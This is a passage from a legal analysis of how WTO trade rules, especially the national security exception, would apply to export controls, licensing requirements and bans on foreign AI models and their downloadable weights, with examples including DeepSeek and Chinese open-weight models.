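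The United States agreed to consultations but replied that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement cannot review. It let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia. Jaffe records three revisions of China's request, in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025. China dated the last one 10 January 2025, five days before BIS published its entry for model weights, so the complaint doesn't mention model weights.

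China could have asked for a panel after 60 days of failed talks. It had not done so when Jaffe wrote in April 2026, and no panel is known to have been requested by early December. A victory would be hard to enforce because the loser can block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. China also licenses its own exports, so if it persuaded a panel that every discretionary licence breaches Article XI, other governments could use the ruling against its controls on rare earths and, if weights are goods, against its October draft on AI.

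### Keeping a foreign model out

The Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its R1 model in January 2025 both as a free app and as weights that anyone could download. Governments reacted mainly to the app:

- Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 January 2025.
- South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in mid-February. They resumed in late April, after changes to its privacy practices.
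- Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in early February, and Taiwan told its government agencies not to use them.
- In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent users' data to China.

None of these measures stopped a private company in those places from downloading R1 and running it on its own servers. In the United States, concern has since spread to the weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report of 20 November 2026 in which the Republican chairs of two House committees call American companies' reliance on Chinese open-weight models a security risk. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work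 and sensitive infrastructure.

A ban on a foreign model faces different rules depending on whether it targets the app, the weights or the government's own use:

| Rule | Hosted app | Downloaded weights | Government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XI and national treatment | Do not apply | Apply if downloads are goods | National treatment exempts government purchases |
| Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade | Does not apply | Applies if downloads are goods and the ban concerns their characteristics | Exempts the government's own purchasing specifications |
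| GATS market access and national treatment | Apply if the country has opened the sector | Protect foreign hosts, if the country has opened the sector | Exempt government purchases |
| GATS most-favoured-nation treatment | Applies | Protects foreign hosts | Exempts government purchases |

#### The hosted app

A total ban on a hosted model is a market access limit if the country has opened data processing to suppliers abroad. The Appellate Body held in *US – Gambling* that a complete prohibition amounts to a quota of zero, so Article XVI covers outright bans as well as numerical limits.

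Most real measures are less direct than a ban. Italy's order against DeepSeek applied a privacy law that covers every company handling Italians' data, not a rule against Chinese chatbots. Such a law is normally domestic regulation, which GATS treats much more leniently than a quota, even when one company can't comply and has to leave the market. China could argue that the effect on DeepSeek was the same as a ban. Italy could answer that DeepSeek could return by complying, as OpenAI did in 2023, about four weeks after the same authority blocked ChatGPT.

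South Korea's regulator recommended that DeepSeek pause new downloads, and DeepSeek agreed. The recommendation may still fall under GATS, which defines a measure to include administrative action in any form. But the pause is a weak example of a quota because it lasted ten weeks and existing users could keep using the service.

National treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment both depend on whether two services are "like". An Italian chatbot and DeepSeek's app compete for the same users, so a rule that banned only Chinese apps would probably violate both obligations unless an exception applied. Soprana expects AI to complicate likeness, and also thinks that GATS limits depend partly on which body carries out a policy. For example, if Apple or Google removes an app from its store because a regulator has reported it as illegal, there may be a government measure to challenge, but there is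 none if the company acts on its own initiative.

A country that made no commitments on computer services in its schedule may ban all foreign chatbots, but it may not ban Chinese ones while admitting American ones, because most-favoured-nation treatment still applies.

#### Downloaded weights

If downloads are goods, GATT covers a ban on using foreign weights as well as a ban on importing them, because national treatment extends to rules on a product's use. GATT would still apply if the United States left K3 on Hugging Face but forbade power companies to run it.

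Panels decide whether imported and domestic products are "like" by comparing their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and consumers' tastes. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body held that a health risk can affect this comparison, because asbestos fibres that cause cancer differ physically from safer substitutes. A government could similarly argue that weights that help an amateur write malware differ from weights that don't, but it would need test results to support this. A model's Chinese origin is not a physical difference, and an American developer's open model may carry the same risk.

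The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade adds stricter rules for goods. It covers mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or related production methods. A government may not make these requirements more restrictive than necessary for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security, and must normally base them on international standards where suitable ones exist. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) counted 31 published standards and 36 in preparation from the main international subcommittee on AI.

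Da Fonseca Azevedo points out that whether AI fits this agreement at all is an open question. Governments already notify AI rules to the committee that runs the agreement, which is modest evidence that AI fits. But a government may notify a rule because it covers machines containing AI, or as a precaution, without conceding that a model is a product. A rule about hosted chatbots alone would fall outside the agreement, which covers only products.

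The reason for a ban also matters. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the EU had banned seal products with an exception for those from hunts by indigenous communities. The Appellate Body held that who hunted the seal was not a characteristic of the product. By analogy, compare three rules for downloaded weights:

| Rule | Is it about the product's characteristics? |
|---|---|
| No model may produce working malware when tested | Yes |
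| No model may be trained on stolen personal data | Only if the training method is sufficiently related to the product |
| No model may come from a Chinese developer | Probably not |

The last rule would fall outside the technical barriers agreement, but this would help the government little, because GATT's ordinary rules would still apply and the rule discriminates by nationality more openly than the other two.

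If downloads are services, China has much less basis for a complaint, since Moonshot does little or nothing for people who download K3. A ban on running Chinese weights would hurt American firms that host them, but China can't bring a claim over an American company's domestic business. If a host in the United States is foreign-owned, its home government could bring a claim, but would have to rely on American services commitments. Classifying downloads as services therefore weakens the rules against both import bans on free weights and export controls.

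#### Government use

WTO law leaves governments largely free to choose what they buy. Article III:8 of GATT exempts products "purchased for governmental purposes", and Article XIII of GATS exempts government purchases of services from all three main obligations. Australia's and Taiwan's restrictions on official use fit this pattern. The separate Government Procurement Agreement limits discrimination between its members, but China, which applied in 2007, is not known to have joined.

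Free weights don't fit the wording of the GATT exemption well, because a ministry that downloads K3 hasn't purchased anything. A complaining government could therefore argue that national treatment applies to a ban on free foreign weights in public offices. A panel would probably resist that argument, because it would let a government refuse a product priced at $10 million but not the same product offered for free.

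The House chairs' proposal on federal contract work is more open to legal challenge. The Appellate Body held in *Canada – Renewable Energy* (2013) and *India – Solar Cells* (2016) that the GATT exemption applies only if the product facing discrimination competes with the one the government buys. The governments in those cases bought electricity but discriminated against foreign generating equipment, so the exemption didn't cover them. A federal agency that bought accounting software and forbade the contractor to write it with a Chinese coding model would face the same problem, because accounting software doesn't compete with a coding model.

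| What the rule says | Government purchase? |
|---|---|
| The agency won't buy access to a Chinese model | Yes |
| The contractor may not use one to write the agency's software | Doubtful under GATT; untested under GATS |
| A company with any federal contract may not use one for its private customers | Probably not |
| A private power company may not use one | No |

The last two rules regulate private businesses. If weights are goods, China could challenge these rules under national treatment, and the United States would need an exception to justify them.

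### Privacy and public order

GATT and GATS both have general exceptions for protecting public morals and for enforcing laws that are consistent with WTO rules. GATS adds exceptions for maintaining public order and for protecting people's privacy when companies process their personal data, both of which are relevant to hosted models. The public order exception applies only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

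Under either agreement, a government relying on these exceptions normally has to show that its measure is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would reasonably achieve the same aim. It must also apply the measure without arbitrary discrimination. The United States failed this second test in *US – Gambling* because it couldn't show that its ban on remote betting applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

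The privacy defence is strong for the DeepSeek app, which sends users' questions to servers in China. South Korea's temporary suspension is easier to defend than a permanent ban, since DeepSeek changed its practices and returned to the market. A regulator that kept a ban after such changes would have to explain why they weren't enough, and why it tolerated an American or European app that handled data the same way.

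The same defence is weak for restrictions on downloaded weights. When a hospital in Milan runs R1 on its own servers, its patients' questions stay on those servers, so an Italian ban on the model would do nothing to stop data from reaching China. A government could object that the software around a model may send data abroad, but it could then inspect or block that software without banning the weights.

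The House chairs mainly worry that removing Chinese models from American companies would take years once the companies depend on them. Dependence on a foreign supplier is neither a privacy problem nor an immediate threat to public order, so if Congress turned the chairs' proposals on private infrastructure into law, the government would have to rely on the security exception.

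## The security exception and frontier models

GATT has had a security exception, Article XXI, since 1947. Negotiators in the 1990s copied most of it into Article XIV bis of the WTO's services agreement, GATS, and Article 73 of the WTO's intellectual property agreement. Under all three, a member may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and may act to meet its United Nations Charter obligations on peace and security.

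The part that matters for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action also has to fall into a listed category:

| Category | GATT Article XXI | GATS Article XIV bis | Intellectual property, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissionable materials and their sources | Fissionable and fusionable materials and their sources | As in GATT |
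| Military | Traffic in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", and in other goods and materials to supply a military establishment | Supply of services to provision a military establishment | As in GATT |
| Emergency | Action in time of "war or other emergency in international relations" | As in GATT | As in GATT |

### Arms, supplies and services

For a model that can find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, the closest phrase in GATT is "implements of war". The same weights could help an army shut down an enemy's power stations or help a bank find holes in its own network, so a panel would probably ask what the developer made the model for. A version that a defence contractor fine-tuned to attack power stations would qualify much more easily than a general assistant that is also good at hacking.

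GATT's clause on supplying a military establishment covers trade in ordinary goods, such as boots and fuel, but only if the trade has that purpose. If weights are goods, the clause covers licensing them to a foreign army's cyber unit. It also covers selling them to a dealer who buys for the army, because it includes indirect supply. It does not cover selling the same weights to a Brazilian bank.

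GATS has no arms clause. A government that restricts hosted access can use the military category only if the service provisions a military establishment. "Provisioning" suggests catering and transport, but a subscription that helps an army's hackers choose their targets is probably close enough. The result for a dangerous model therefore depends on both the buyer and the classification:

| Foreign buyer | Weights, if they are goods | Hosted access |
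|---|---|---|
| An army's cyber unit | Fits | Fits |
| A company that buys for the army | Fits | Fits |
| A criminal gang | Fits only if the model is an "implement of war" | Does not fit |
| A bank testing its own defences | Fits only if the model is an "implement of war" | Does not fit |

The restriction must also be one "relating to" the military trade. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first WTO ruling to interpret the exception, the panel noted that the same words elsewhere in GATT require a "close and genuine relationship" between a measure and its aim. A ban on sales to a dealer that supplies the army easily meets that standard, but a ban on all sales to stop that one dealer is harder to defend.

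No WTO panel is known to have decided a case on the military category, and the panels in disputes so far have examined the emergency category. Ikeda (2023) interprets GATT's version of the military category phrase by phrase and, drawing on the Russian case, argues that a government cannot decide alone whether the category applies.

### Who judges

The United States argues that the exception is entirely "self-judging". USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019) reads "which it considers" as covering both the listed categories and the need for the measure. On this reading, a government's claim that there is an emergency settles the matter. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* quotes the broader American position that national security issues are "political matters" that WTO tribunals cannot review. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of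 the United States of America* (2021) also argues that members did not give up the right to judge this for themselves when they joined the WTO.

The panel in the Russian case accepted that the grammar allows the American reading but rejected it because the categories limit a government's discretion, and they could not do so if the government also decided whether it had met them. Whether a war exists is also a fact that outsiders can check.

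The drafting history supports the panel. In 1947 the American delegation rejected a War Department proposal to let each member interpret the exception for itself. An American delegate then told the other governments that too wide an exception would permit "anything under the sun". The United States can cite the same delegate's view that nobody could accuse a member of breaking the rules by acting under the exception, although an affected member could still seek redress. But this view gives the United States only limited help, because he was describing action that met the exception's terms.

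### What the panels decided

Ukraine brought the Russian case because Russia had stopped lorries and trains from carrying Ukrainian goods directly across their shared border to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The goods had to go through Belarus, and Russia banned some of them from crossing its territory. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels don't qualify unless they raise defence, military or public order interests. The panel found that the situation between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 qualified, and the UN General Assembly had recognised it as involving armed conflict.

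The panel let Russia decide what its essential security interests were and whether the restrictions were necessary, but held that a government must act in good faith. This means the government must describe the interest well enough to show that it is genuine, with more detail required the further the emergency is from war. The measure must also be at least a plausible way to protect that interest. Russia won, even though it had described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information.

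*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) shows how a government can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017. That August, the pirate broadcaster beoutQ began showing the channels of the Qatari sports company beIN. Qatar complained that beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue and that the Saudi authorities would not prosecute the pirates.

The WTO panel found that there was an emergency and accepted that preventing Qataris from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact. It refused to excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ, because prosecution would not have required contact with any Qatari. beoutQ's piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, including European football leagues.

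On 9 December 2022, four panels ruled on American duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, after complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The American evidence included G7 and OECD statements about excess steel capacity. In the WTO's 2022 report on China's complaint, the panel did not find an emergency. Kobayashi's *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* explains that the panel required a situation at least comparable in gravity to war. Third World Network reports that all four panels recommended that the United States bring the duties into line with GATT. The US Trade Representative's office rejected the "flawed" reasoning and said it did not intend to remove the duties, according to FXEmpire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*.

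Twelve days later another WTO panel ruled on an American requirement that goods made in Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had introduced it after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. The panel agreed that the law had caused international tension, but found no "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations. The two sides still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services, for example. The panel concluded in 2022 that the United States had not shown an emergency.

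The United States responded to the panel's ruling that it would "not cede our judgment" on essential security to the WTO, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO rejects US 'Made in China' labeling on Hong Kong goods*. In *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) doubt that stronger evidence would have changed the result, because the panel set such a high threshold.

The 2022 panels seem to have been stricter than the panel in the Russian case. Relations between the United States and China could count as "heightened tension", but they are harder to describe as a near-breakdown while the two countries still trade and keep their embassies open. The outcome of a case about AI models could depend on which standard the panel applies.

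### Appeals that nobody can hear

WTO members normally adopt a panel report unless a party appeals. They must then wait for the Appellate Body, which has no members, so an appeal blocks adoption indefinitely. Saudi Arabia appealed the report on its intellectual property measures on 28 July 2020, and antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) explains that members can't consider the report until the appeal ends. The United States also appealed the steel and origin marking rulings. Chaisse and Olaoye note a possible contradiction, since the United States left the Appellate Body without members by blocking appointments.

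WTO members have adopted only one panel report on the security exception, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, in April 2019. Russia won that case, but the report rejects the argument that the exception is self-judging. The other reports aren't binding, so the losing governments have no duty to comply and the winners can't get permission to retaliate.

Some governments, including China and the EU, have agreed to send appeals in WTO disputes to arbitration. If the EU complained about Chinese controls on weights, the case could therefore end in a binding award. The United States has not joined them, so it could appeal a ruling against its own controls and keep them in place.

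### Three measures tested

#### A licence for every foreign person

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. A panel hearing a complaint about this requirement might never need to consider the security exception, because hosted access is a service and GATS gives foreign customers few rights against a supplier's own government.

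Protecting American networks from foreign military hackers is an essential security interest. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

It is much less clear that there was an emergency. States spy on each other constantly, and the campaign did not bring relations near breakdown. The United States could reply that its own delegate explained in 1947 that the drafters had in mind the American trade controls of 1939 to 1941, before the country entered the war. Those controls were a precaution, but a war was already under way in Europe. No such event supports a control on what a model might make possible later.

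The order also covered Canadians and Japanese, with whom the United States had no emergency, but the security exception might still apply. According to Chaisse and Olaoye, the origin marking panel accepted that an emergency can involve more than two members, so the United States could cite its relations with China in a case brought by Canada. It would then have to explain why restricting Canadians protects it from China.

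The risk that Chinese hackers would pose as Canadians connects the order to security more closely than Saudi Arabia could connect its failure to prosecute beoutQ, and the order would probably meet the low plausibility standard. The order did nothing about hackers who posed as Americans, but a panel does not assess how well a measure works.

The military category would not justify the order, because a developer that sells a chatbot subscription to a lawyer in Toronto is not provisioning an army. An order limited to companies that supply foreign military intelligence would fit the category much better.

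#### China's draft catalogue

China's October 2026 draft would require export licences for some AI models and ban the export of others. Whether each entry has a plausible link to an essential interest depends on what it covers:

- **Agents built mainly for defence.** The link is obvious. If the technology counts as goods, China could also call it an implement of war and would not need an emergency.
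- **Models trained on "core data".** China could argue that users might extract state secrets from the weights.
- **AI that generates malicious code.** The link to security is strong, though it would be weaker if China left access through an API unrestricted.
- **Models among the top ten in the world.** This looks most like protection of a commercial lead. The ministry could answer that the ablest models are also the most useful to foreign armies.

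The Russian panel's main example of bad faith was a government relabeling trade interests as security interests. The top-ten entry is the closest match, although a panel that requires only plausibility might still accept the ministry's answer.

China would have more trouble naming an emergency for the entries outside the military category. It could cite its technology conflict with the United States, including the American chip controls, but economic conflict is not enough by itself. The draft also applies to every destination, so China would have to explain why requiring a licence for exports to Brazil protects it from the United States.

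China's position in other disputes is awkward too. It challenged the American steel duties and has a pending complaint about the chip controls. In the Russian case, it argued for wide discretion over what counts as an essential security interest. It could consistently ask for that discretion now, but a loose definition of "emergency" would help the United States in the steel and chip disputes.

#### A ban on a rival state's models

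Suppose the United States forbade private power companies to run Chinese model weights. Keeping the electricity on is an essential interest by any definition, but whether the ban is connected to that interest depends on the reason the government gives.

Hacking ability would be a poor reason to single out K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in tests by British and American government institutes in July 2026, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. If power companies could still run those American models, the government would struggle to justify banning K3 for its hacking ability.

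The fear that a developer hid a flaw in its weights, perhaps under pressure from its government, is a better reason to invoke the exception. The government invoking it would need to show that this concern was genuine, but the good faith test doesn't require proof of a flaw. That government could also refuse to disclose secret evidence. But Russia could say little because its emergency was so close to war, and the United States would have to say more if it were not at war.

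Some other countries could easily justify the same ban. Ukraine could ban Russian models on almost the same reasoning that excused Russia's transit restrictions. India also had a stronger case for blocking TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020 than the United States would have for this ban, because a border clash had killed 20 Indian soldiers two weeks earlier.

### Whether classification still matters

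If security can excuse all these measures, asking whether weights are goods or services may seem pointless. The emergency category has the same wording in all three agreements. A panel can also consider the exception first, as the panel in the Russian case did. It reasoned that an emergency changes the circumstances so much that a panel need not ask whether the measures would have broken the rules in normal times. A panel could therefore dismiss a complaint about weights without classifying them. And a government that won't accept any ruling on its security won't change its conduct because of how a panel classifies weights.

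This view is quite persuasive as applied to the United States, but it assumes that the exception succeeds. In the seven reports so far, it succeeded completely only for Russia. It excused one of the two Saudi measures and none of the American ones. When the exception fails, the panel must apply the ordinary rules, which differ for goods and services.

Classification also affects whether a government has to justify an export restriction. Restricting exports of a service often breaches no obligation, in which case the government doesn't have to say publicly which country it regards as a threat. Classification also affects the security exception's military category, since only GATT and the intellectual property agreement mention arms.

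GATT's security exception begins "Nothing in this Agreement", so it might not excuse a breach of a separate agreement on goods. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a panel can decide for itself whether a product requirement is stricter than national security requires. A ban on weights that fail a security test could therefore face closer scrutiny if weights are goods.

If a country wins a binding ruling, classification affects how it may retaliate. Retaliation normally starts in the sector where the breach occurred. All goods count as one sector, so if weights are goods, China could respond to an unlawful American ban on its weights with duties on American soybeans. If they are services, the sectors follow the W/120 list, and China would start with American business services, the group that includes computing. It could retaliate in other sectors only if that were impractical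 or ineffective.

The security exception varies more in trade agreements outside the WTO. Garg (2024) identifies four formulations in modern agreements and asks which best covers cyberthreats. Some treaties keep the old text, including the *2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA* (2025), which amends ASEAN's agreement on trade in goods. RCEP adds a category for protecting critical public infrastructure, including power and communications. Japan could use it to keep Chinese models out of its power grid without claiming an emergency. The CPTPP and the USMCA have no list of categories, so classification matters least under them once a government invokes the exception.

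At the opposite extreme, some treaties omit the words "which it considers". The International Court of Justice interpreted two of them, in a 1986 ruling on the United States' treaty with Nicaragua and a 2003 ruling on its treaty with Iran. In both cases the judges decided for themselves whether the American actions were necessary, and found that they were not. Those two treaties have ended, but the United States still has similar ones with other countries, including Japan. These have separate rules for trade in products and for the treatment of companies, so a government using one to challenge an American restriction would still have to classify the AI model.
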